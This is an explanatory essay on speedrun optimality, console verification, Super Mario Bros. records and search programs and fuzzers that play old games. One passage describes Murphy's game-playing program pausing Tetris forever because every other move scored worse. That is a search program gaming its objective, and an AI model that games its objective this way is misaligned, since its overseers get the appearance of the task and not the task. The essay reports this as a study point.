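Later work raised the estimated difficulty. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), generalised Super Mario Bros. is PSPACE-complete, and *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (2024) extends such results to other games in the series. The 2024 paper cites a wiki's list of glitches in Super Mario Bros. 2, presumably because a glitch that let Mario slip past an obstacle could break a proof that relies on the obstacle.

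*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proves that no program can decide, for every possible level in the New Super Mario Bros. games and Super Mario Maker, whether the player can finish it. The levels can stay a fixed size, but the proof lets any number of enemies gather in one place and either removes the time limit or makes it exponentially long. A crowd of enemies can then act as a counter that holds a number of any size, and a level with a few of these counters can imitate any computer program.

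NP-hardness results don't apply directly to a single cartridge. In Alyosha's *Open Problems in TASing*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, one member asks whether anyone can prove a TAS optimal without trying every input. Another replies that a problem must have arbitrarily large instances to be NP-hard, and a particular game on a particular console doesn't. A puzzle that fits in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares takes a fixed time to solve, though that time may be absurdly long. The member who replied suspected that players could prove some runs optimal and suggested starting with the simplest games.

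### Dragster

In Dragster, a simple early game for the Atari 2600, the player races a car by pressing the accelerator and changing gear. In 1982 Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds, which nobody matched in 35 years. According to the NHRA, the American drag-racing association, a player called Omnigamer obtained the game's code, had a computer optimise every element of a run and could not beat 5.57 seconds. Twin Galaxies removed Rogers' record in 2018.

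Omnigamer had published a spreadsheet that reproduces the game frame by frame. MrWint, writing on TASVideos, worried that the real game might allow something the spreadsheet didn't, and disassembled the program again, which has only about 800 instructions. The spreadsheet's calculations were right, but one of its starting conditions was wrong. Omnigamer had assumed that the engine speed shown on the tachometer always starts at a multiple of 3. Starting a new game doesn't reset that number, so a player can carry over any value up to 31 from the previous race.

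MrWint then searched for the best time from every starting engine speed and every position of the game's frame counter, and none was below 5.57. A general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of rules, reached the same limit from Omnigamer's model in about seven minutes. There are around 10¹⁰¹ ways to press the two controls in a race of that length, but the car's state is only a handful of numbers, so the solver can rule out huge numbers of input sequences at once. The solver found that a car starting in second gear could reach 5.51, but Omnigamer found no way to start in second gear.

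This is as close to a proof as any speedrun has come, but it depends on the model matching the program. MrWint began from Omnigamer's list of memory addresses, so the two readings of the code weren't completely independent. Errors in the emulator's timing don't matter, because the in-game clock counts passes through the game's main loop.

### Arkanoid

Chef Stef tried to do the same for a whole game, Arkanoid. A run lasts about eleven minutes, but the player makes a real decision only once or twice a second, when the ball reaches the paddle or something random is about to happen. In Chef Stef's list of these decisions, a launch has 4,800 options, from 48 paddle positions and up to 100 frames of delay, and a bounce has at most 12. By this count, a ten-second level has about 10¹⁵ possibilities, and the program can drop any sequence of inputs that loses a ball or falls behind the best known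 time.

The first version of the search ran in an emulator and tried only thousands of lines of play an hour. Chef Stef needed billions and so copied the parts of the game that affect play into a fast separate program. To test the copy, Chef Stef fed it the inputs of the 2007 run and corrected it until its memory matched the emulator's throughout. The search then took a year on six processor cores and beat the old run by 1 minute 13 seconds. In two of the 36 levels, the 2007 author had already found the fastest solution by hand.

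Chef Stef claimed to have searched six levels exhaustively, although one of them, level 21, is also listed among the levels searched least thoroughly. The searches of eleven more levels relied on assumptions that Chef Stef considered very unlikely to be wrong. The level 6 solution, for example, is optimal unless a better one breaks 18 blocks in the last 88 frames. The searches of the remaining levels used riskier shortcuts.

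eien86 later improved the run with a different search, described on TASVideos, which made 2.5 trillion re-records in a month on 64 cores. It found a faster solution for level 24, one of the eleven. The two runs are the same there until eien86's collects a power-up one or two frames earlier. A reader pointed out that Chef Stef's program was supposed to try every frame on which the player can collect it, and asked why it had missed this. The copied engine might contain an error, or the program might have rejected the line too early. The reader also suggested a more innocent explanation, that the two runs entered the level with different scores and so got different random numbers. In level 32, eien86's run loses a ball, which Chef Stef's rules forbade.

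Chef Stef also chose not to look for glitches. The copy omits the code for graphics, sound and menus, and the program considers only the listed decisions. So even in the levels it searched exhaustively, it found the fastest ordinary play, which a glitch could still beat. A search like this would miss errors such as the object overflow in The Lost Levels.

### When the console disagrees

An emulator's f can differ from the console's, as with the missing crashes in Super Mario 64, so players replay runs on real hardware. They call a run console-verified if it finishes on the console as it did in the emulator. Around 2009, a TASVideos user built a device that sends a recorded list of inputs to an NES through its controller ports. Its best-known successor is TASBot, which a team led by the player dwangoAC created in 2013 and has often shown at charity speedrunning events.

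Some published runs fail this test. *Impossible TASes*, by Alyosha, describes a 12-minute run of Mega Man. The graphics chip regularly interrupts the processor, and at the start of Ice Man's stage the run needs the interrupt to arrive at one particular point in the program's execution. The run fails on a real console, and it goes wrong in the same way in BizHawk, another emulator.

A timing error of one clock cycle can be enough to make recorded inputs fail. The NES processor stops for 513 or 514 cycles while it copies a block of graphics data, depending on whether the copy begins on an odd or an even cycle. One emulator had these two cases reversed. The errors would normally average out, but most of the copies in Battletoads begin on the same kind of cycle, so the emulator kept counting 514 where the console takes 513. The extra cycles eventually made the game lose a frame in a menu. This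 changed the random numbers, and the recorded inputs then failed in the third level.

Other failures come from the console. Some games read memory that they have never set, and its contents when the power comes on can vary. Alyosha started the thread *Console De-Verified* to collect runs that had failed on real hardware, expecting many old ones to fail because of inaccurate emulators, but one player there concluded that neither better emulation nor better TAS-making could fix the memory problem. For some NES games, players have since worked around it by first running a special cartridge that fills the memory with known values, then swapping in the game. This works for Monopoly, though sometimes only after a couple of tries.

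The replay device can also be at fault. Stray electrical pulses can make it send the next input too early, so builders make it ignore new pulses for a few millionths of a second after each one, according to *Console Verification R & D*. TASBot has failed in live shows because of interference from crossed wires. Even so, Alyosha judged in the same source that in most cases the replay devices were far ahead of the emulators.

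Emulator accuracy varies greatly between consoles. A post in *Published movies that rely on emulator errors* said that almost all of the site's runs for the Sega Genesis came from an inaccurate emulator and failed on hardware. On the Nintendo 64, players can reliably verify runs of Super Mario 64 on the console only because the game reads the controller in an unusual way. A more recent run of that game on TASVideos, optimised for the console's timing instead of the emulator's, finished in 4 minutes 15.78 seconds. For PC games, the game program has to match the one used to make the run. Replaying the Sonic Mania run requires building the game from reconstructed source code with particular settings, because an outdated copy of the engine can put the inputs out of step.

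### Inputs that no ordinary player can make

The direction pad on an NES controller is a single piece that tilts, so a player can't normally press left and right together. An emulator can send both, because the console reads each button separately. Programmers had little reason to plan for that input, and it is useful in some games. Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Any% Strategy* lists a tool-assisted speedrun that uses left and right together and finishes in 4 minutes 54.03 seconds, and one that follows the rules for human players and finishes in 4 minutes 54.28 seconds, about fifteen frames slower.

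Forbidding simultaneous presses of opposite directions leaves 144 button combinations per frame instead of 256. That still allows about 3 × 10¹²⁹ input sequences for one second of play, so the rule barely makes the search easier. But it changes the best run, so a run can be optimal only for a stated set of allowed inputs.

A TAS of Super Mario Bros. 3 breaks the assumption that the player makes one input per frame. A small fault in the NES makes the processor send the controller extra requests to read its buttons, so the game can register more presses than took place. The TAS changes the A button about 8,000 times a second, or more than 130 times a frame, and uses the glitch to run custom code. The fastest version reaches the ending in 13 frames, about a fifth of a second. In 2016 TASBot used this method to finish the game on a real console in under a second. A program that tried all 256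 button combinations once per frame would never have found this method.

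## How long and how far human players have searched

People playing Super Mario Bros. by hand have spent years trying to match a tool-assisted run of 4 minutes 54.265 seconds, and by the end of October 2026 they were two frames behind it. Maru370 made that run in 2019 under the rules for human players, beating the previous best run of that kind by one frame.

The table shows selected any% records. The gap is the distance in seconds from 4:54.265, a target that nobody knew in the early years.

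| Date | Time | Player | Gap | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | 9:51 | Casion | 296.7 | Earliest recorded run |
| January 2004 | 5:14 | Scott Kessler | 19.7 | |
| October 2006 | 5:05.397 | Scott Kessler | 11.13 | |
| 10 April 2007 | 5:00.355 | andrewg | 6.09 | Wrong warp in World 4-2, wall jump in World 8-4 |
| 24 December 2010 | 4:59.690 | andrewg | 5.43 | First run under five minutes |
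| 1 July 2013 | 4:58.159 | andrewg | 3.89 | Faster wrong warp in World 4-2 |
| 25 June 2014 | 4:57.693 | Blubbler | 3.43 | Bullet Bill glitch in World 8-2 |
| 6 October 2016 | 4:56.878 | darbian | 2.61 | Flagpole glitch in Worlds 1-1 and 4-1, with the Bullet Bill glitch |
| 20 October 2017 | 4:56.528 | darbian | 2.26 | Flagpole glitch in World 8-3 |
| 25 September 2018 | 4:55.913 | Kosmic | 1.65 | Clip in World 1-2 |
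| 13 November 2020 | 4:55.430 | Niftski | 1.17 | Faster Bullet Bill glitch |
| 7 April 2021 | 4:54.948 | Niftski | 0.68 | Flagpole glitch in World 8-1 |
| 6 September 2023 | 4:54.631 | Niftski | 0.37 | "Lightning 4-2" |
| 18 December 2025 | 4:54.415 | averge11 | 0.15 | Better play in World 8-4 |
| 2 June 2026 | 4:54.365 | LeKukie | 0.10 | Better play in World 8-4 |
| 31 October 2026 | 4:54.299 | Niftski | 0.03 | Better play in World 8-4 |

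The early records come from Twin Galaxies, which banned glitches. The record fell by five seconds in 2007, when andrewg submitted a run with glitches to Speed Demos Archive. The 39 records since then have lowered it by only about six more seconds.

### The 21-frame rule

The gains became small partly because of the timer between levels, which lets players save time only in steps of 21 frames, or 0.349 seconds. Players compare it to a bus, because reaching the stop early doesn't make the bus leave sooner. The any% route uses two warp zones and goes through eight of the 32 levels. Seven of them end with a wait for the timer, and World 8-4 is the only one where every frame counts.

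GamesRadar+'s *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* reports that Niftski's September 2023 run set the first new record in 395 days and finished 22 frames behind the tool-assisted run. The previous record was 32 frames behind. It lost 21 of those frames by missing one bus in World 4-2, so it must have lost the other 11 in World 8-4. Niftski's new run caught every bus, using a trick that saved 21 frames in World 4-2, but he was 11 frames slower than before in World 8-4, so the record improved by only 10 frames.

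Since then, players have been able to gain time only in World 8-4. Eight records in just over three years cut the gap from 22 frames to two.

The fastest time known to be possible is 4:54.265, which players call the theoretical limit and TechSpot describes as the fastest possible time. *Speedrunning and path integrals* (2024) points out that nobody has proved which route is best and that no theoretical tool exists for constructing the best one. MrWint's program found no time to save in the any% run, but it could search only the kinds of movement he had modelled. If someone found a way to finish any of the seven levels early enough to start the next one 21 frames sooner, the limit would drop by 21 frames, ten times the remaining gap.

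### Tricks that players first thought only tools could do

At the end of most levels in Super Mario Bros., Mario touches a flagpole, the flag comes down and he walks to a castle. If he touches the pole while partly inside the block at its base, the game skips the lowering of the flag, which usually saves 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. To get Mario into the block, the player must position him to within a fraction of a pixel. Tool-assisted runs used this flagpole glitch while players still thought it impossible by hand.

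A glitch hunter called sockfolder wrote a program that tried Mario's possible movements by brute force, and found a way that people could repeat. The method appeared on YouTube in September 2016, and Kosmic set a record with it on 4 October. World 8-1 took until April 2021, because players also had to start the level with a precise backward jump. (Mario accelerates faster going backwards.)

The Bullet Bill glitch does something similar in World 8-2. Mario bounces off a flying enemy into the flagpole block, and the game skips his walk to the castle. In 2016 darbian managed it about one time in ten. Players now wait a set time on the title screen so that the game's random events make the enemy leave its cannon as early as possible.

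"Lightning 4-2" took longer to appear in human runs. Players normally reach the warp zone in World 4-2 by climbing a vine. The game stores only one destination at a time for pipes and vines, which is also what makes the Minus World possible. If Mario is 20 pixels further forward on the screen than usual, he can reach the warp zone through a pipe instead, which saves about five seconds. Players gain those pixels by making him bump into things while moving backwards. In 2007 the trick took three bumps. By 2013 andrewg had done it with two, which saved another 21 frames, but darbian later put his own success rate at about 3 per cent.

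In 2018 HappyLee, who makes tool-assisted runs, worked out a version one bus faster than the others. It needed a jump on an exact frame after a wall clip, which players thought was too hard to do by hand. KingOfJonnyBoy replaced the clip with a bump into a coin block and a wall jump. Niftski first tried this method in runs in 2021 and used it to set the September 2023 record, five years after HappyLee's idea.

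Mario Kart players have waited longer to complete some shortcuts. According to GamesRadar+'s *Mario Kart Wii Rainbow Road shortcut completed for the first time*, players making tool-assisted runs found the Rainbow Road shortcut in 2016, and a person first drove it almost 13 years after the game's 2008 release. GameSpot's *New Mario Kart DS Shortcut Found Almost 20 Years Later* reports a similar delay for a 2005 game. In both cases, players already had the idea but found it difficult to carry out.

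### New errors in old games

While Super Mario Bros. players were competing over single frames, the game already contained the object overflow that lets them run their own code. The any% record showed that players had nearly perfected one route through the game, but it was little evidence of how many errors remained elsewhere in the program. The table lists some other late discoveries.

| Game | Released | Found | Years | Effect |
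|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 1985 | 2026 | 40 | Players can run their own code on the disk version, but too slowly to beat the record |
| The Lost Levels | 1986 | 2025 | 39 | The best tool-assisted run gets 19 seconds faster |
| Super Mario 64 | 1996 | 2024 | 28 | A door opens from the side where it had always stayed shut |
| Ocarina of Time | 1998 | 2019 | 21 | The record falls from about 17 minutes to under 10 within months |
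| San Andreas (PC) | 2005 | 2026 | 20 | The record falls from nearly three hours to 54 minutes |
| Trackmania Nations Forever, track D06 | 2008 | 2021 | 13 | A shortcut leads to new records |
| Trackmania Nations Forever, track A02 | 2008 | 2022 | 14 | The record falls from 15.44 to 15.28 seconds |
| Mario Kart Wii, Luigi Circuit | 2008 | 2022 | 14 | Players get a new shortcut |

The discoveries in the four Nintendo adventure games and San Andreas were program faults or new uses of them, while those in Trackmania and Mario Kart were new routes through tracks. San Andreas players had thought they understood the original PC version much better than the remaster, according to the Polish site gram.pl, but the new trick still cut the record time by about two-thirds.

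A02 is a simple Trackmania track that takes about 15 seconds. The claim that players missed a shortcut there for 14 years is partly right. The fullest account is Coconote's *A02 Race History & Shortcut Discoveries* (2024), a set of notes that seems to summarise a video. The dates fit, since Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* (2024) gives 2008 as the game's release year. But the notes show that players were looking for a shortcut by 2010. That year, one player suggested flipping the car backwards over a wall. His attempt took 16 seconds, slower than the record of 15.61.

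In 2021 donadigo's tool TMInterface let players build Trackmania runs frame by frame. They used it to reach 15.17 seconds with the old shortcut idea, though hardly anyone could have driven that run by hand. In 2022 a player found a different approach, at a precise angle between two trees, which was slightly slower with tools but possible by hand. The first human run with it took 15.42 seconds, and the record later fell to 15.28. Players had known for twelve years that a shortcut might exist before they found one that people could drive.

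The D06 shortcut seems to have been an oversight. Sledziewski writes in *Gamers Needed 13 Years to Find This Obvious Shortcut in Trackmania* that it looks obvious once you know about it. On a third track, D07, players had discussed a skip for over a decade, and most thought it impossible until someone did it, according to PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line*.

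### What the record curves predict

For *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla (2021) collected 1,462 record runs from 22 categories in 15 games. In most categories the improvements shrank over time. In some, a new series of large but shrinking gains followed, presumably after a sudden discovery. Forecasts based on the dates of past records did no better than assuming the record would stay the same, but forecasts based on the number of past records worked better. Sevilla suspected that progress depends on the total amount of play, which is hard to measure because many players submit only their best runs.

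Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used 1,731 records from 25 categories. If R_t is the t-th record in a category, their model puts the typical next gain at

log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = A × t^β.

For small gains, the left side is close to the fraction of the time saved. The average values, fitted to the first 50 records of each category, are about 0.083 for A and −0.93 for β. With these values, the first improvement is typically about 8 per cent, the tenth about 1 per cent and the forty-ninth about 0.2 per cent.

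The 95 per cent range around this curve covers a factor of about 54, so when the typical gain is 0.2 per cent, the next one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.6 per cent. In a five-minute game, that is between a tenth of a second and nearly five seconds. Erdil and Sevilla's forecasts of the size of the next improvement had an average error of 3.20 per cent, against 3.33 per cent for always predicting no improvement. The model's advantage was larger over eight weeks, with an error of 3.17 against 3.99 per cent. A few big jumps caused most of the large errors, and every model they tried had trouble predicting those jumps. They left sudden breaks in the trend out of the model because too few categories had one.

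The model also doesn't show how close a game is to its limit. If β is below −1, record times level off above zero, and otherwise they keep falling towards zero. When the model is fitted to only the first ten records, β is about −1.3, and times would level off at a little under two-thirds of the first record. When it is fitted to fifty records, the times never level off above zero. Someone who looked only at the early records would have thought the players were closer to the limit than they were.

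For Super Mario Bros., the average curve may make the opposite error and overestimate future gains. It suggests gains of about 0.7 seconds at the game's current stage, but the last eight averaged 0.04 seconds because the frame rule and the known route leave no room for larger gains. People who know how the game works can recognize this limit, which a curve fitted to other games doesn't take into account.

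Erdil and Sevilla also tested the simplest theory of records, in which every attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Under this theory, the n-th attempt has a 1/n chance of setting a record, and if players make attempts at a steady rate, the wait between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In the speedrun data, the waits stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so players are either making attempts more often over time or improving their methods, and probably both.

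Other fields show similar patterns. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, programming contests and Formula 1, but not video games. They found long periods without progress and short bursts of records. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. This makes progress somewhat predictable in the near future and much less so in the long run. Their model reproduces the pattern by mixing small refinements of the best solution with occasional fresh starts. The Super Mario Bros. records loosely fit this description, with two new records between August 2022 and August 2025 and six in the next fourteen months. But Yin and Wang count attempts, not days, and the burst has a more ordinary explanation.

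### What drives discovery

On 30 September 2025 Wyrmwood, a woodworking company, offered $5,000 and a Mario-themed desk to whoever held the Super Mario Bros. record on 1 January 2026. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrun legend returns to the most competitive category*, this brought Niftski back to any%. On his first day he tied the record on his second run and broke it two hours later. Three records before the deadline cut the gap from 15 frames to nine. Players gained another seven frames in the ten months after the prize ended, so money wasn't their only motive. LeKukie, who set the June 2026 record, had been playing on a slower Brazilian console until other players donated equipment.

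All of this improved how well people played a known route, but new glitches have mostly come from other sources. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classifies 237 known glitches in four Mario games and describes how players look for them. Players rarely use the methods of security researchers, such as fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of varied inputs. Instead they study the game's code and try to recreate odd events that someone reported, or repeat the same action many times in case something goes wrong. In *The Wind Waker*, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before someone did it by accident, and it took more years before anyone could repeat it.

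The crash in The Lost Levels and the Ocarina of Time glitch also began with odd events that someone noticed by chance. Players who could inspect the code and memory turned each into code execution within about a month. Discovery isn't always quick for people who can read a program, though. For example, threecreepio worked on Super Mario Bros. for a long time.

Trackmania gives the clearest evidence that tools help. The game is fully deterministic, and its replay files contain only the player's inputs, according to *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*, the forum post that announced TMInterface. TMInterface can run the game dozens of times faster than normal and save and restore its state. The A02 shortcut followed within about a year. One case can't show how much the tool contributed, but players had been trying by hand for more than a decade.

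### Games that few people have searched

These examples come from some of the most popular games ever made. Erdil and Sevilla found 25 categories with at least 50 records among the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com, and only 53 among the 1,000 most popular. Most of the site's 20,000 or more games therefore have far fewer records than Super Mario Bros.

Glitch counts support the same conclusion. Forward and colleagues studied 237 glitches, about 59 per game. An older survey they cite, by Bainbridge and Bainbridge, covered 751 glitches in 155 games, or about five per game. The two projects collected glitches differently, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is more likely to exist because far more people have looked for glitches in Nintendo's best-known games than because those games have twelve times as many errors as others.

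Even the Mario lists are incomplete. Forward and colleagues took their list from a fan wiki, and they warn that it includes only the glitches players know about and thought worth writing down. The table above can't show how often new errors are found in old games, because late discoveries make the news only when the game is famous. Other software may be searched even less. Forward and colleagues suspect that very few people are still looking for bugs in Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program from the 1980s.

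## Search programs and fuzzers that play games

Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters rarely use fuzzing. But programmers have run fuzzers and similar search programs on old console games since at least 2013. Without training a neural network, these programs repeatedly try inputs, often random ones, and build on the results that look useful.

1. Keep a store of game states that earlier attempts reached.
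2. Pick one of them and return to it.
3. Play on from there for a short time with varied inputs.
4. If an attempt reaches something new, add it to the store.

The second step reduces the number of attempts the most. Suppose a level takes ten difficult jumps and random button presses get Mario over each one about once in a hundred tries. A program that always starts at the beginning needs about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, attempts to make all ten. A program that saves the state after each successful jump needs about a hundred attempts per jump, or a thousand in total. A Hacker News commenter called this an advantage over reinforcement learning agents, which can't take back a move.

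In a deterministic game, the store can hold lists of inputs instead of states. 8bitworkshop describes a fuzzer for text adventures, which are games played by typing commands. When the game prints a new phrase, such as "West of House", the fuzzer saves the commands that led to it. It picks a saved phrase as a goal, favouring recent ones, and replays that phrase's commands with random ones mixed in. The more often it reaches the goal, the less it varies the commands.

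### What counts as new

Text adventures describe most new situations in words, but other games don't, so someone has to decide what the program should treat as new. That decision largely determines what the program can find.

Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run a line of code that no earlier input had reached. This works well for programs that read files but poorly for platform games, whose engines run much the same code on every frame. Line coverage barely distinguishes Mario at the start of a level from Mario at the flagpole.

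IJON, a fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues published in 2020, lets a person add short annotations to a program's source code to mark which values matter. In Super Mario Bros., the useful value is how far Mario has got, which the fuzzer could not work out from the code. With that hint, it could finish most of the levels.

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference as a new state. Mario's position includes fractions of a pixel and the game's timers change constantly, so almost every frame would be new and the store would fill with near copies. Programs therefore group similar states into buckets and keep only a few examples from each. Antithesis' *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* explains how this can go wrong. The company sells automated software testing and practises on NES games. In Castlevania, its program gave priority to examples with more time left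 on the level's clock and the hero at full health. But a healthy hero with plenty of time may still be about to die. If the program keeps that example and discards the others in the bucket, every attempt from there fails and the search stalls. The hardest part of the game for Antithesis was a set of three spiked ceilings.

A measure based on progress through the level also hides errors that don't immediately affect that progress. The way to run custom code in Super Mario Bros. starts with an overflow that fills two unused bytes and changes nothing on the screen. A program that keeps only states in which Mario has got further might cause this overflow by accident, but the overflow wouldn't make it keep that state and build on it.

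### Getting the objective from a recording

Tom Murphy avoided writing the objective by hand. His 2013 paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*, describes a program that first analyzes a recording of a person playing. It searches the NES's 2,048 bytes of main memory for bytes that tend to go up during play, then combines them into ordered lists that work like the digits of a number. If a list has the level first and Mario's position second, reaching the next level counts as progress even though his position goes back to zero.

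The program then plays without any description of what Mario or a Goomba is. It tries short button sequences from the recording, looks ahead to see how each one changes the lists, and goes back when a choice turns out badly.

Murphy's program exploited bugs that weren't in the recording. In Super Mario Bros., Mario can kill a Goomba by touching it while he is moving downwards, even if he isn't above it, and the program did this repeatedly. The game's programmers had used Mario's direction as a shortcut for checking whether he had landed on the enemy, much like the simplified test in Super Mario Bros. 2.

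Its play in Tetris became better known. Dropping a piece earns a few points immediately, so the program stacked pieces badly and soon filled the screen. Just before the last piece ended the game, it pressed pause and stayed there, because every other choice made its numbers worse. Pausing is an intended feature, so this is an exploit and not a glitch under EZScape's distinction, but it shows how literally a search program follows its objective. Antithesis said on Hacker News that Murphy's paper was one of the reasons it chose NES games for its own research.

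### Inputs that players wouldn't try

Random input triggers some errors that careful players miss. Antithesis says its programs, like some tool-assisted runs, press opposite directions at the same time. It says its team used these programs to finish The Legend of Zelda and found many bugs in the process.

Researchers who write game-playing programs often remove this advantage. Cook and colleagues explain that these researchers limit a program to sensible moves to save time, and let it decide less often than the game updates. Super Mario Bros. runs at 59.97 frames per second, but a well-known research competition based on Mario lets each program choose a move only 25 times a second. Each decision therefore covers about 2.4 frames, so a program could not perform a trick that needs one exact frame of the original game. Robin Baumgarten won that competition with a program that searches ahead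 for the best path. Its narrow escapes look much like a tool-assisted speedrun, but it was playing a game similar to Super Mario Bros., not the original.

A copy of a game may also lack the original's errors. A bug garbles Pac-Man's last level so badly that nobody can finish it. Researchers held Pac-Man competitions in the 2010s on their own version of the game, so no entrant could have reached that level, however well it searched. Chef Stef's fast copy of Arkanoid had the same limitation.

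Antithesis runs the original games in an emulator, so its programs can use the games' original bugs, but they are not especially fast players. At conferences, Antithesis used to invite people to race its fuzzer through the first level of Super Mario Bros. An Antithesis employee who posts as wwilson recalled on Hacker News that the fuzzer was winning easily at one event until three professional speedrunners came past and beat it. In the same discussion, he said the company wanted to set a tool-assisted record.

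### All the levels of Tetris

Tetris is a hard test for a search program because the game has no ending. Pieces fall faster as the level rises, and the player continues until the stack reaches the top. For many years, people got stuck around level 29, where the pieces speed up sharply. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes a long attempt at Antithesis to get further. The company names its meeting rooms after games it has beaten, and one had been called Tetris since 2021. By early 2026, teenage players had gone far beyond the company's program.

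In January 2022, Nintendo Life (2022) reported on a run in which a program played NES Tetris for over an hour. The score display broke, the colours went strange, and the game crashed. According to Fortune (2024), a run by a program called StackRabbit led players to make a spreadsheet of the conditions that cause a crash. On 21 December 2023, thirteen-year-old Willis Gibson used that knowledge to become the first person to crash the game, at level 157.

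The crash happens because adding points takes too long. In *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, negative-seven explains that the code for adding points for cleared lines takes longer at higher levels. By 702 lines at the latest, the score has reached its maximum of 999,999, and the game keeps resetting it to that number during the addition, which takes still more time. Eventually, the work for one frame takes longer than the frame lasts. Many NES games lag when this happens, but Tetris can crash.

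Grieser's goal was to get past the crashes to what players call rebirth. The game stores the level in one byte, so after level 255 it returns to level 0 and the pieces slow down again. Michael Artiaga, aged sixteen, was the first person to reach rebirth, on 6 October 2024, after 81 minutes and about 3,300 lines, according to *Is Tetris infinite?* in Popular Science. He played a modified game that avoids the crash, according to Gamepressure's *Miracle of „Rebirth” in Tetris Becomes a Reality*. The player Justin Yu told MIT News that reaching rebirth in the ordinary game would be very difficult, because from level 249 almost every piece risks a crash.

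Grieser used the unmodified game. One fuzzer controlled 32 emulated consoles, sending each a byte of button presses for every frame and reading chosen values from its memory. A component that Antithesis calls the tactic produced the inputs, and another, called the strategy, evaluated the results and selected where to continue. The system kept only occasional snapshots of the game and rebuilt any other state by replaying the inputs from the nearest earlier snapshot.

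The tactic used a little knowledge of Tetris. It assumed a piece was ready to fall, chose a random column and rotation, and pressed down repeatedly. Grieser later gave each piece a small chance of shifting sideways as it fell, and to his surprise the search moved through the levels much faster. He wrote on Hacker News that he doesn't think the shifts mainly helped pieces to fit. The game's choice of pieces depends on the player's inputs, so he suspects that dropping a piece in column 3 and moving it there from column 4 lead to different pieces afterwards. If so, the extra movement gave the strategy more futures to choose from. He hadn't tested this properly.

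If he is right, the search was manipulating luck, as people who make tool-assisted speedruns do on purpose. Another contributor to the same discussion noticed that the successful runs contained unusually many long bars, the pieces that can clear four lines at once. The strategy's scoring rule favoured long bars, so the search had dropped most of the runs that got few of them.

The objective had to change as the search got further. Antithesis normally counts a game as beaten when its program finds inputs that reach the ending, but Tetris has no ending. One stage of the work, Project 999999, was presumably named after the maximum score. The score stops rising after at most 702 lines, and Artiaga needed about 3,300 to reach rebirth. If a search used only the score as its guide, it would have no basis for ranking positions during almost four-fifths of the lines before rebirth.

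Grieser's final objective got the search to level 160, where it stopped making progress. He was about to move to another department and expected to have no more time for the project, but he eventually got past that level and reached rebirth.

The result may not hold on a real console. Grieser used the emulator FCEUX, and BiggieBlog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* describes an earlier run in the same emulator by the player quad8. That run reached level 256 in the unmodified game, with presses of start and select that seem to have helped it avoid crashes. When BiggieBlog removed one press of select, which only affects the box showing the next piece, the game crashed immediately. Vi Grey, who had replayed one of BiggieBlog's runs on a real NES, then tried quad8's inputs on the console, and the game crashed at level 160.

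### Search programs against human testers

Nobody knows how many errors Tetris or Super Mario Bros. contains, so these runs can't show what share of them a search program finds. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) avoided this problem by building three small puzzle games and adding 45 bugs to them, which they made by deleting or altering lines in the games' rules. The games had four levels each and used grids of 6 by 7, 8 by 9 and 10 by 11 squares. In the simplest, the player picks up a key and goes to a door. Fifteen people played the games to find bugs, producing 427 recordings.

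One of their programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends more time on the branches that have gone well. For 300 milliseconds before each move, it repeatedly followed promising branches, added a new move, simulated up to eight more moves from there and used the result to update its estimates. The other program, Sarsa, learned by trial and error how good each move was in each situation.

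Both needed a new measure of novelty. If a tester walks into a wall and the wall holds, the game's state doesn't change, so a program that looks only at that state can't tell that it has tested the wall. Ariyurek and colleagues gave the programs a second grid that recorded what they had tried, where, and from which direction, with attacks kept separate from movement. The programs earned a reward for trying something, up to a limited number of times.

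The researchers also had to tell the programs what to test. For the "synthetic" agents, they started from a diagram of how the game should progress and inserted one odd action, such as attacking the key, into each copy of a route. They used separate copies because a bug that crashed the game could hide others. The "human-like" agents worked out their goals from recordings of the human testers and applied them to levels that weren't in those recordings.

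The table shows the share of each game's bugs that the fifteen people found between them and that tree search found over five runs.

| Testers | 6 × 7 game | 8 × 9 game | 10 × 11 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen people | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Tree search with human-like goals | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Tree search with synthetic goals | 100% | 76% | 80% |

The people did well as a group because they tried different things. No one person found everything, and the synthetic Sarsa agent beat most of them individually. On the 8 by 9 game, even a simple agent that followed only the intended routes found over 40 per cent of the bugs and beat half of the people, who hadn't tried all the routes. In a single run, Sarsa usually found more bugs than tree search. But tree search makes random choices, so its runs differed and together found more bugs than any single run.

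The clearest example of a bug that search found and people missed was a fake wall in the smallest game. It looked solid but let the player through. The human testers hadn't checked every wall, and the human-like Sarsa agent, which had learned from one of them, missed it too. Tree search came across it in some of its runs. Like the invisible walls of Super Mario 64, the fake wall looked no different from its surroundings.

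People were better than the agents at following up a discovery, an ability speedrunners depend on heavily. A tester who found a wall that lets the player through would try pushing other objects through it as well. The human-like agents learned from this to test walls in general, but not that this particular wall was special. Testers also solved the puzzle in the largest game in ways that the agents couldn't easily copy.

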